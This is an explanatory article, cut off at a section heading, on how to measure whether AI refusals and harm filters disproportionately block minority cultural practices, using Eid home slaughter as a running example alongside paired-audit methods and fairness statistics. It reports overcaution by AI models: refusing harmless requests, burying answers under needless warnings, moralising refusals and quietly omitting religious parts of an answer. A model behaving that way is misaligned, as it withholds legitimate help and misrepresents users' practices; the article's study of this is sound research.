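# Do AI Refusals and Harm Filters Disproportionately Suppress Minority Cultural Practices? Methods and Evidence

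## What refusals and harm filters do, and what would count as disproportionate suppression

Companies use refusals and harm filters to keep their AI systems from causing harm. A chat model refuses when it declines all or part of a user's request. A harm filter is any automated step that removes, blocks or flags text or images judged harmful, either in a model's training data or in its conversations with users. Both let through some dangerous material and stop some harmless material. Since the late 2010s, researchers have been asking whether the harmless material they stop comes disproportionately from minorities, including speakers of minority dialects, religious communities, people who use folk medicine, LGBTQ people and indigenous peoples. "Disproportionately" can mean several things, and studies differ in which one they measure.

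### Where a text can be stopped

In an invented example of an ordinary request, a man asks a chat model how to slaughter a goat at home for Eid al-Adha, the festival at which Muslims who can afford it sacrifice an animal and share out the meat. A good answer would cover the animal's age and health, the timing after the Eid prayer, naming God, making one quick cut across the throat with a very sharp knife, draining and cooling the carcass, and whether local law allows slaughter outside a licensed slaughterhouse. Decisions at several points affect whether he gets that answer, starting long before he asks.

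A language model learns from a large collection of text, much of it from the web. Before training, developers remove some of this text with pretraining filters, which use word lists or classifiers. The developer sets the filtering rules, and outsiders rarely see them in full. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the model's sources and mentions "safety filtering" before training. It names keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers as possible tools for filtering material that is illegal under EU law. It gives no word list or threshold.

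The developers of the open model Apertus disclosed more about their filtering. *Apertus* (2025) reports that they trained a toxicity classifier (a model that scores how abusive or offensive a text is) for each of nine languages, then removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. This rule removes 5% of the German pages and 5% of the Portuguese pages regardless of how much abuse either set contains. Violence is one of the categories the classifiers were trained on, so a page describing the knives and blood of Eid slaughter could plausibly be removed without later users knowing it had existed.

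After pretraining, the developer trains the model to answer some requests and decline others, usually starting from a written document. Anthropic uses a constitution for its Claude models. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the constitution's principles to critique and revise its own responses during training. Under Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic fixes the outer limits, "operators" (businesses that build products on Claude) can tighten or loosen the defaults within those limits, and users can adjust whatever the operator leaves open. OpenAI describes a similar chain of command from the company through developers to users. So the man with the goat might get a full answer from a general-purpose app and a refusal from a supermarket's recipe assistant that runs on the same model. Refusals can also vary by user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026),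 the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk.

Many products add a guard model, a language model trained to label requests or answers safe or unsafe under a list of harm categories. Whoever trains the guard chooses the categories. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared three guards. Meta's Llama Guard has fourteen categories derived from Meta's own usage policy, and MD-Judge has 66 from a research benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context or policy. On the same web sentences, Llama Guard agreed only loosely with the other two (Cohen's kappa of 0.34 and 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

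The company that installs the guard then picks the cut-off, and that choice may matter just as much. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran a small version of Qwen3Guard on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, in eleven languages. It flagged 40% to 50% of them in ten of the languages when only "unsafe" verdicts counted, and 78% to 85% when "controversial" verdicts counted too.

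Users may not notice this kind of filtering. Anthropic agreed only after a backlash to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026). OpenAI lists offline detection as a layer behind trained refusals and live classifiers, so a conversation that passes at the time may still be detected later.

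Finally, suppose the man gets his answer, films the day and posts the video. The social media platform then applies its own moderation policy, mostly through classifiers, with some human review. The platform's owner writes that policy, subject to each country's laws.

### What the user receives

Blocking is the bluntest outcome, because the user gets only an error message or nothing at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 chat models, and in 2% of cases a safety filter blocked the exchange before any reply appeared. They treat this as close to the most minimal refusal possible, since it comes with no explanation.

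A refusal in words at least gives him something to argue with. Li and colleagues sorted the reasons models give into lack of ability, company policy and ethics, and found that most refusals rested on ethics, often in language that presented the request itself as wrong. All their requests were harmful, so the results show how models refuse but not how often they would refuse this man. Still, a refusal on ethical grounds can take the same form in his case. If he is told that killing a goat at home is cruel, he doesn't get the instructions and also hears his religion judged.

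The model may also answer but bury the steps under advice to consult a vet, warnings about trauma to children and a suggestion that he buy the meat from a butcher instead. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid adding needless warnings, refusing over very unlikely harms, giving watered-down help without saying so, and judging requests by superficial features. They describe the risk of excess caution as "just as real" to Anthropic as the risk of harm.

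If a user asks how to slaughter a goat for a ritual, a model might give clear, competent instructions for stunning and butchering it but leave out the prayer, the blessing and the sharing of the meat. Those instructions describe a different act from the one the user asked about, but a test that counts refusals would record no problem because the model complied.

Researchers have a name for the harm in that last case, erasure, which they share with linguistics, gender studies and indigenous studies. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, found many existing definitions too broad to measure anything with ("lack of adequate representation" of a social group, for instance) and proposed one that makes whoever alleges erasure specify six things. For the goat they might run like this:

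- The *target*, what has gone missing, is the Islamic rite.
- The *object of analysis*, where it has gone missing, is the model's answer.
- The *base knowledge* is whatever the answer ought to reflect. For a general-purpose assistant that plausibly includes writing about Eid in languages other than English, even if the developer trained it mostly on English.
- The *background conditions* are a social or historical pattern that one would not want to see repeated, such as a habit in majority media of leaving minority worship out or treating it as a curiosity.
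- The *alternative* is an answer that repeats the pattern less: the same butchery, with the rite in place.
- The *de-emphasis* is the difference between that alternative and what the model wrote.

Whether something meets the definition depends mostly on the background conditions, and choosing those conditions is a moral judgement. Someone who sees no such pattern will see only an incomplete recipe. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that researchers often invoked unequal power but did not always say between whom, which makes their measurements hard to assess. The definition also covers more than chat answers. For example, a blocklist meant to stop racist speech can stop people from discussing race at all, in which case the target is the topic itself.

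### Which practices, and what risks

"Minority cultural practice" here includes ways of speaking (African American English, queer slang, a reclaimed slur used among friends), worship, healing with herbs or ritual, open expression of a sexual or gender identity, and ceremony, including ceremonial dress. A practice counts as "minority" relative to the people whose writing and rules shaped the system. Muslims number well over a billion and are the majority in dozens of countries, yet their practice can still be marginal to a model trained largely on English web pages.

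Some of these practices, such as speaking a dialect, carry no more risk than their mainstream equivalents. Others carry real risk: herbal preparations can interact with prescribed drugs, and a long fast can be dangerous for a diabetic. The man slaughtering the goat can cut himself, the meat can spoil, and a clumsy cut makes the animal suffer. People also dispute whether slaughter without prior stunning is inherently cruel. Many animal welfare advocates believe it is, while many Muslims and Jews regard a properly performed cut as humane. The law often favors the practitioner in such disputes. In the legal essay *Epistemic Subordination*, Abiri and Towfigh (2026) point out that religious exemptions exist to permit what majority norms would otherwise prohibit.

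A higher refusal rate for a minority practice is therefore not in itself an error. Declining more questions about herbal abortion than about herbal tea, for example, is weak evidence of bias. A more informative test uses a matched pair, meaning two requests that are alike in content and risk but differ in the dialect, group or practice involved. The obvious match for the goat request is one from a smallholder who wants to slaughter a goat at home for the freezer. Even this pair is imperfect, because the smallholder will probably stun the animal first, and anyone who considers stunning decisive will say the risks differ.

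### Errors in both directions

An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that the model should have answered. False positive is the wider term for any harmless item that a system flags or refuses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags or refuses. Identifying either requires a reference label, which is a human judgement of whether an item is harmless. Community members and outside annotators may well disagree about that judgement.

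Under-protection is the opposite failure, in which a system misses real harm aimed at a group or expressed in its language. A guard that treats every mention of Eid slaughter as violence may still allow a politely worded post urging neighbours to drive out a Muslim family. Sabadin and colleagues cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's moderation systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

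Measuring only one of these errors can be badly misleading. One of the systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested was a simple keyword list, which matched very little Arabic of any kind. It flagged only 4% of the harmless look-alike sentences in Arabic, compared with 53% in English, so by false positives alone it treated Arabic speakers better. But it also missed every Arabic sentence that expressed hatred without slurs or insults.

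### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim is that a filter flags a group's content more often. This claim concerns the flag rate, the share of all texts by or about a group that a filter marks as harmful, rightly or wrongly. Stranisci and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged 38% of web sentences mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. This gap alone doesn't show that the filter was wrong, since web pages that mention trans people may contain more pornography or abuse.

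A gap in flag rates does not establish the stronger claim that the filter flags the group's *harmless* content more often. Suppose a filter blocks 10% of requests about herbal remedies and 5% of requests about pharmacy medicines. If 6% of the herbal requests and 1% of the pharmacy requests were dangerous, and the filter caught all of those, then it wrongly blocked about 4% of the harmless requests on each subject.

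Stranisci and colleagues had two annotators read 500 of their sentences, and the annotators would have kept 91% of what the guards flagged. This suggests a great deal of over-flagging. But both annotators were linguistics students, and the sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which the systems disagreed. The 91% is also for the whole sample, so it cannot show that the mistakes affect trans people more often than anyone else.

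The third claim is that members of the group lose more when the system errs. This could be true even if error rates were identical. A smallholder whom a chat model turns away can find many butchery guides in English, while someone looking for a rite that few people have written down may have nowhere else to look online. Abiri and Towfigh make a version of this argument. They write that a minority school can choose its own books, but no minority community can train its own foundation model, because training costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs more text than most minority languages have. They argue from law and political theory and do not measure the loss. Their argument probably also applies to some people more than others, since a family with an experienced uncle or a local imam loses little when a chatbot declines to explain Eid. Stranisci and colleagues' study gives a more concrete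 idea of what is lost when text is removed, because its annotators explained why they would keep particular sentences. Of the main reasons they gave, practical information was the most common, and others included the representation of a group and first-person testimony.

### Why it might happen

Researchers have proposed four main causes, which overlap. One is that individual words trigger refusals. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added a single harm-related word, irrelevant to the request, to prompts that eight open chat models had answered without it. Refusals rose in every model, by as much as 49 percentage points. The models were fairly small, and the largest commercial ones may be less sensitive to such words. Still, a question about Eid slaughter can hardly avoid "slaughter", "throat" and "blood".

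Skewed training data is another possible cause. If a word for a group appears mostly in abuse, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Filters aimed at something other than harm may also contribute. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, compared how well a small model had learned each term with the scores that one dataset's pretraining filters gave the term. The model's grasp of the slang was significantly related to quality scores but not to toxicity scores, which points to filters meant to remove badly written text.

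Annotators' beliefs can affect the labels that classifiers learn from. Sabadin and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. One set of labels can therefore lead a classifier to both over-flag and under-protect the same people. Sabadin and colleagues attribute both failures to systems that judge harm by a message's form and ignore what the message does. They acknowledge that this is largely an inference, and they work with a company that builds its own safety systems.

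The remaining suggestion is that a model trained on little text about a practice defaults to caution. But knowledge alone does not seem to determine how a model behaves. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, correctly answered a test of knowledge about cultural taboos in every language tested, yet the safety of the three models compared across languages still varied with the language of the question. Teaching a model more about Eid might therefore do little to change its refusals.

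## How a difference in refusal or flagging is measured

Researchers have to show that a model refuses one group more often before they can explain why. One refusal of the man with the goat proves little, because the same model might have answered him a minute later, or it might refuse everyone who asks about killing an animal at home. An audit accounts for both possibilities by sending the model many matched pairs of requests, several times each, and comparing the answers.

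### Building the pairs

An auditor pairs a minority practice with a mainstream activity of equal risk. For home slaughter at Eid, a reasonable choice in the United States is field-dressing a deer (opening and gutting the carcass where the animal fell). Both involve a sharp knife, a lot of blood, and intestines close to meat that people will eat, and the person doing either may well be a beginner. Requests about either also need words like "knife", "blood" and "carcass", so vocabulary is less likely to explain a difference in how often they are refused or flagged.

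The two requests don't fully match, because the deer is already dead and the man with the goat is partly asking how to kill. One remedy is to compare questions about gutting, cooling and storing the goat with the same questions about the deer, and questions about cutting the goat's throat with questions about killing a wounded deer at close range. If a gap appears only in the questions about killing, the model may be reacting to the killing and not to Islam. The auditor should choose the comparisons before seeing any answers, since anyone who tries enough of them will eventually find a gap.

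The easiest way to write matched requests is to leave a blank in a sentence and fill it with different groups. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) combined 800 templates with 41 groups to make 32,800 requests. Each request asked for demeaning text about a group, so refusal was always the right answer, and the study measured how unevenly models protected the groups. The same design works for harmless requests that mention an identity. It doesn't work for cultural practices, because changing one word can't turn a question about Eid slaughter into a comparable question about deer hunting.

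Someone has to write both requests in a matched pair, preferably someone who has taken part in the practice described. An outsider may write a request that no Muslim or deer hunter would type, and the model may then refuse because the wording is strange. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a procedure that would suit this task. It collected social norms, most of them specific to one of 49 countries, partly from researchers living there. Three people reviewed each norm, and those reviewing country-specific norms had lived experience of the culture. A norm was kept only if two of the three confirmed its label as universal or specific, which cut 4,345 candidates to 3,323. When two annotators relabelled 100 norms from scratch, their kappa was 0.78. For matched pairs, the reviewers would instead judge whether the two requests carry the same risk.

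*SCOPEBENCH* also found that models' errors depended on how the question was phrased. When models had to label a norm as universal or culture-specific, the largest errors came from treating universal norms as local, which GPT-4.1 did 70% of the time. When the question was about one country at a time, all 21 models more often made the opposite mistake of treating local norms as universal. A model's accuracy at labelling norms barely correlated (0.09) with how it handled a user who had a norm wrong. An auditor should therefore vary the wording, and should ask for the instructions themselves instead of asking the model whether such a request is acceptable.

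### Sending each request more than once

Researchers should send each request in a new conversation, to the same version of the model, under the same operator settings and from an account with no history, since a difference in any of these could change the answer. They should also send each request several times, because chat models' answers are partly random.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the wording is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different labels (refusal, partial compliance or compliance) across runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three runs and 97.8% with ten.

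Larsen tested small models on plainly harmful prompts, so the exact figures may not apply to a large commercial model answering a question about Eid. But Larsen also found that results were less stable for prompts a model was more likely to comply with. Harmless requests that look dangerous are probably borderline in the same way, which would make repeating each prompt more important in this kind of audit.

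Random flips don't favor either side of a pair, so they mostly add noise, which hides small gaps. Taking the majority result of three or five runs removes some of this noise, but the repeats don't count as extra cases. Sending 400 pairs five times each still gives a sample of 400 pairs.

### Reading the answers

The auditor then sorts the answers. Four labels cover most of what a user might receive:

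- A *full answer* gives the steps in usable detail.
- An *answer with a warning* gives the same steps plus, for example, advice to call a vet or a paragraph on cruelty.
- A *partial answer* explains how to choose and butcher the goat, say, but not how to make the cut.
- A *refusal* contains no usable steps, however friendly the tone.

Omission needs a separate column, since an answer can be full on this scale and still leave out the prayer.

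Researchers define these categories differently. Khorramrouz and Levy count an answer that complies but adds a disclaimer as a partial refusal, which would include every warning about cruelty. Larsen uses "partial" only for answers that give limited information with caveats. The choice affects the results. The average share of prompts that changed label fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial answers with compliance, and to 11.4% when he merged them with refusals. If auditors report all four counts, readers can group the answers themselves.

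Few auditors have the resources to have people read every response from hundreds of pairs, each run several times. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three ways to automate the work: searching for stock phrases, running a classifier trained to spot refusals, and prompting a general-purpose language model to judge the responses.

Phrase searches miss polite refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked a list of 31 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", against human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses the list flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones in indirect language. A judge model trained for the task missed only about 7, but wrongly flagged about 13 real answers as refusals. A phrase search did better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), agreeing with human annotators on 90% of responses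 to XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting over-refusal, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier.

Misses of this kind can create a gap or hide one. Suppose a model refuses deer questions with "I can't help with that" and Eid questions with "many families find it easier to order from a halal butcher". A phrase search would count the deer refusals but miss the Eid ones. It would also count "I cannot stress enough how sharp the knife must be", from a helpful answer, as a refusal.

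AI judges can also mistake answers for refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa, and used a small Google model to decide which replies were refusals. Three people read 500 of the replies it had labelled refusals and found, by majority vote, that 136 (27.2%) contained an answer. Typically, the model being surveyed said it had no data but then gave a number, or declined to offer a personal opinion but then supplied the requested value as an illustration. In other cases, a model that was supposed to answer as a resident of the country answered as an AI assistant, and the judge labelled that a refusal.

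The judge's mistakes were also unevenly spread across models. Zahraei and colleagues measured how much more often each model refused sensitive questions than benign ones. Correcting the judge's labels reduced the average gap across all 26 models only from 7.3 points to 6.2, but it reduced the gap for FANAR-1.9B, an Arabic-specialized model that tends to ramble and hedge, from 20.5 points to 1.9. Without the correction, a study of that model alone would have reported a large effect that was almost entirely due to the judge's errors.

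### How a judge's errors become a gap

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula behind this problem for judges that mark answers right or wrong. Applied to refusals, it becomes:

share labelled refusals = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Here r is the true refusal rate, sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of real answers that it labels as answers.

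Suppose a model refuses 10% of both Eid and deer requests, and the judge detects 90% of the refusals in each group. The model's answers about Eid contain more warnings, and the judge misclassifies some of those answers as refusals, so its specificity is 93% for Eid and 98% for deer. The measured refusal rates are then 15.3% for Eid and 10.8% for deer, a gap of 4.5 points even though the true rates are equal.

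If people label a sample of the same answers, the auditor can estimate the judge's error rates and turn the formula around:

r = (share labelled refusals + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty in both the main data and the human-labelled sample. The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because its denominator approaches zero.

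The auditor also has to estimate the judge's errors separately for each side. In the example, separate corrections give 10% for both Eid and deer. A single correction based on the average specificity of 95.5% gives about 12.6% and 7.4%, which widens the false gap from 4.5 points to 5.3. Fiedler found a worse case in real data, where two models answered biology questions and the judge was much less reliable on one model's answers than on the other's. A shared correction ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler compared models, not groups of users, but the algebra is the same.

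A human check therefore needs enough answers of each kind. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) sampled 504 answers, with equal numbers from each combination of model, topic and detector verdict, because a simple random sample would have contained too few refusals. The annotators did not see the study's other measurements. For the Eid audit, the auditor would also have to balance the sample by which side of the pair each answer came from, then weight it to match the proportions in the full set of answers before estimating the judge's errors.

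Adding a second judge from another company is an easy extra safeguard. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports that two judges agreed on the direction of the gap for 42 of 44 pairs of identities, and that the other two pairs had gaps close to zero. Both judges also agreed closely with a human annotator on 1,540 answers (kappa above 0.89). Two judges can still make the same mistakes, so a second judge doesn't replace the human check. If a judge's instructions include worked examples, the answers used to check the judge should not include them. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, none of the 25 examples in the judge's instructions was among the 100 answers used to test it.

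### False positive rates, differences and ratios

Once the labels are reliable, the basic measure is simple:

false positive rate = harmless items flagged or refused ÷ all harmless items

The matching measure for under-protection is the false negative rate, or miss rate, the share of harmful items that get through. An auditor can compare two groups by subtracting their rates or dividing them. Rates of 9% and 4% differ by 5 points and have a ratio of 2.25. Rates of 0.9% and 0.4% have the same ratio but differ by only half a point, so far fewer people would notice. The ratio also changes if the auditor counts answers instead of refusals, since answer rates of 91% and 96% have a ratio of about 0.95. It is safest to report both groups' rates so that readers can calculate either comparison.

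With more than two groups, one common summary is the false positive equality difference, which adds up the gaps between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) points out that this measure requires a yes-or-no decision, so it depends on where the cut-off is set.

False positive rates also depend on what goes into the denominator. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about courts that detain defendants before trial. If more people who would not reoffend enter the system and the court releases them all, its false positive rate falls, even though it still wrongly detains the same people. Similarly, an auditor who adds 400 questions about Eid recipes to 400 harmless questions about slaughter will roughly halve the false positive rate for Eid, even though the same slaughter questions are still refused.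 This is another reason to match requests on risk as well as topic.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor sends 400 pairs to a model and counts only outright refusals. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Deer request refused | Deer request answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eid request refused | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Eid request answered | 8 | 356 | 364 |
| Total | 16 | 384 | 400 |

The model refuses 36 Eid requests (9%) and 16 deer requests (4%), so the gap is 5 points. The 8 pairs in which it refuses both requests, and the 356 in which it answers both, don't contribute to the gap. The gap comes entirely from the 36 pairs in which it refuses one and answers the other:

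gap = (28 − 8) ÷ 400 = 5 points

standard error = √(28 + 8 − (28 − 8)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 ≈ 1.5 points

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2 to 8 points. If the model treated the two practices alike, each of the 36 lopsided pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 would occur only about once in 800 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. An ordinary chi-square test, the usual choice for comparing rates, would ignore the pairing.

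It does not follow that the model is making more mistakes about Eid. Suppose reviewers now read the requests and decide that the model was right to refuse 20 of the 36 Eid requests, perhaps because the writer planned to do the killing in a city apartment with a kitchen knife. They think it was wrong to refuse the other 16, and wrong to refuse all 16 deer requests. The 20 dangerous requests leave both the numerator and the denominator:

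Eid: 16 ÷ 380 = 4.2%

Deer: 16 ÷ 400 = 4.0%

The gap almost disappears. The pairs were also badly matched, since the reviewers found 20 Eid requests dangerous but none of the deer requests paired with them. The auditor should rewrite and rerun those pairs before concluding that the model is fair.

The size of the gap depends on which refusals the reviewers accept as correct. If they had accepted only 5 of the 36 refusals, the Eid rate would be 31 ÷ 395, or 7.8%, and most of the gap would remain. Muslims who have slaughtered animals at home may well disagree with reviewers who have not about which refusals were right. Reviewers should at least judge all 800 requests without knowing which ones the model refused, since knowing might sway them. If they read only the refused requests, any dangerous request that the model answered will be counted in the denominator as harmless.

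### Filters that give scores

A false positive rate describes a toxicity classifier at a single cut-off score. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, doesn't depend on the cut-off. (The ROC curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items flagged as the cut-off moves.) Within a group, the AUC has a simple meaning:

AUC = the chance that a random harmful item from the group scores higher than a random harmless item from the same group

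An AUC of 1 means some cut-off would separate the group's harmful and harmless texts perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A low AUC for texts in one dialect means the classifier separates harmful from harmless texts poorly in that dialect, and no choice of cut-off will fix this.

A classifier can have a high AUC within every group and still flag harmless posts that mention one group more often. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) shows this with simulated scores. In a simple invented example, harmless posts that don't mention Muslims score between 0.1 and 0.3, and harmful ones between 0.5 and 0.7. Posts that mention Muslims score 0.25 higher, so the harmless ones fall between 0.35 and 0.55 and the harmful ones between 0.75 and 0.95. The AUC is 1 within each group, but a cut-off of 0.4 makes no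 errors on the other posts and flags most of the harmless posts that mention Muslims.

Borkan and colleagues therefore add two measures that compare scores across groups. One compares the group's harmless texts with everyone else's harmful texts, and it falls when the group's harmless texts score too high, as they do here. The other compares the group's harmful texts with everyone else's harmless texts, and it falls when harmful texts aimed at the group score too low. A platform could give each group its own cut-off, but it would have to decide which group a post belongs to before moderating it.

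Chat models don't output a score when they refuse. An auditor could send each request several times and use the share of refusals as a rough substitute, provided the audit also includes some requests that the model should refuse.

### Why equal error rates and equal calibration conflict

A filter can treat groups equally in two senses. It can have equal error rates, meaning that harmless posts from each group are equally likely to be removed and harmful posts from each group are equally likely to be missed. It can also be calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same probability of harm in every group. For example, 70% of each group's posts that score 0.7 would be harmful. When one group's posts are harmful more often than another's, a filter generally cannot meet both standards.

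The argument became famous through COMPAS, a tool for predicting which criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend at similar rates in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the second fact made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended and 39% of the white defendants did. The quantities obey an equation:

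FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the share of items that are harmful (the base rate), and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that are harmful. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful posts in each of two groups, and 80% of the posts it flags in each group are harmful. Each group writes 10,000 posts. In the group where 10% of posts are harmful, the filter flags 1,000 posts, of which 200 are harmless, so the false positive rate is 200 ÷ 9,000, or 2.2%. In the group where 30% are harmful, it flags 3,000, of which 600 are harmless, so the rate is 600 ÷ 7,000, or 8.6%. A harmless post is almost four times as likely to be flagged in the second group, even though 80%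 of flags are correct in both.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. A system can be calibrated within each group, and give both groups the same average score for harmless items and the same average score for harmful items, only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to meeting all these conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, so allowing a small tolerance wouldn't remove the conflict.

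*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) partially resolves this conflict by calibrating the scores and separately equalizing the error rates of the yes-or-no decisions. It applies the method to COMPAS and removes the imbalance in errors while keeping the scores calibrated. This is consistent with Chouldechova's equation because the PPV must differ when base rates are unequal and error rates are equal, so a flag on one group's post is weaker evidence of harm than a flag on another's. For filters on speech, that may be the better trade-off, since the writer of a harmless post cares whether it stays up, not what share of other flagged posts were harmful.

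The conflict matters most for filters that run on ordinary web text, where base rates probably do differ. A matched-pair audit largely avoids it because the auditor chooses the requests and can make the base rates equal. With ordinary text, the measured base rate also depends on the reference labels. If annotators mislabel harmless African American English as abusive, the group's measured base rate will be too high, and some of the filter's mistakes will be counted as correct decisions.

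### Comparing many groups at once

Audits often cover ten or twenty languages or communities and report the gap between the best and the worst. This gap is misleading even when every measurement is done correctly, because groups that a filter treats identically will still show different error rates by chance. Similarly, if ten people each toss a fair coin 100 times, the gap between the most and the fewest heads will be well above zero. Because the gap is calculated from the luckiest and unluckiest groups, it can never be negative, so the effect of chance doesn't average out over repeated audits.

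Sabadin and colleagues simulated how large this gap should be when the true error rate is 10% in every group. With ten groups of 100 cases each, the expected gap is 9.2 points. A hand calculation gives about the same figure. With 100 cases and a true rate of 10%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 3 points (√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100)), and the gap between the highest and lowest of ten draws from a bell curve averages about 3.1 standard deviations. More of their results, in percentage points, are below.

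| Groups compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Halving the gap expected by chance takes four times as many cases. This gap also grows with the number of groups, so adding minority languages to an audit tends to increase the reported gap even if the filter treats them all the same.

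Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that many common summaries of group differences, including the difference and ratio between the best and worst groups, are too high on average. The inflation is greatest when some groups are small, as minority groups usually are. Dropping the small groups would make the estimates more stable but would exclude the people the audit is meant to protect.

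The bootstrap, the usual way to put an interval around a complicated statistic, fails for the gap between groups. It resamples the data many times and measures how much the statistic varies. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations with ten groups, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval never included a true gap of zero and included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time.

They recommend a permutation test instead. It works like this:

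1. Compute each group's error rate and the observed best-minus-worst gap.
2. Pool all the outcomes, shuffle them, and deal them back out so that each group has as many cases as before. Group membership now has nothing to do with the outcome.
3. Compute the gap again, and repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
4. The average shuffled gap is what equal treatment would produce. Subtract it from the observed gap to get the excess. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one is the p-value.

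If the cases come in clusters, such as twenty sentences from one template, the shuffle has to move each cluster as a whole. Otherwise the test will treat near-copies as independent evidence and find gaps too easily. Sabadin and colleagues shuffled whole clusters in their test of eleven languages.

They would also have auditors publish each group's error rate with its number of cases and a Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works well when errors are rare. If a filter flags none of a group's 50 harmless posts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%, so 50 posts aren't enough to show that the true rate is close to zero. For auditors who want to summarize all the groups and not just the two extremes, they point to the corrected variance that Lum and colleagues developed. On average, the observed variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average sampling noise,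 so the correction subtracts that noise. Lum and colleagues subtract it a second time when they bootstrap, because resampling adds more noise. On a standard dataset of American incomes, uncorrected measures showed statistically significant disparities between groups and the corrected one did not.

These methods need more data than many audits have. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that, with a baseline error rate of 10%, an auditor needs about 200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 per group if the difference is 5 points. These figures barely change between 5 and 20 groups, but they apply to each comparison separately. An audit of ten groups that looks for 5-point differences in both false positives and misses would need about 800 harmless and 800 harmful cases per group, or 16,000 in total.

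All three authors have a stake in how people measure these systems. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, a company that builds software to detect harmful behavior in online conversations. Harding co-founded it, and Kingston advises it. Their broader argument, that filters should judge what a message does and not how it is worded, matches the kind of product Tuteliq develops, which is a reason for caution. Their stake matters much less for the simulations, because anyone can rerun them.

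## Controlled tests of classifiers and guard models: dialect, identity words and slurs

Researchers ran controlled tests on toxicity classifiers years before chat models became popular. Classifiers are easier to test than chat models because they normally give the same text the same score every time, and nobody has to judge whether an output is a refusal. Building the matched pairs and agreeing on the reference labels are still difficult.

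### Early findings, 2018 and 2019

Three early studies are dated because they examined much simpler classifiers than companies use today, but researchers still reuse their methods and data.

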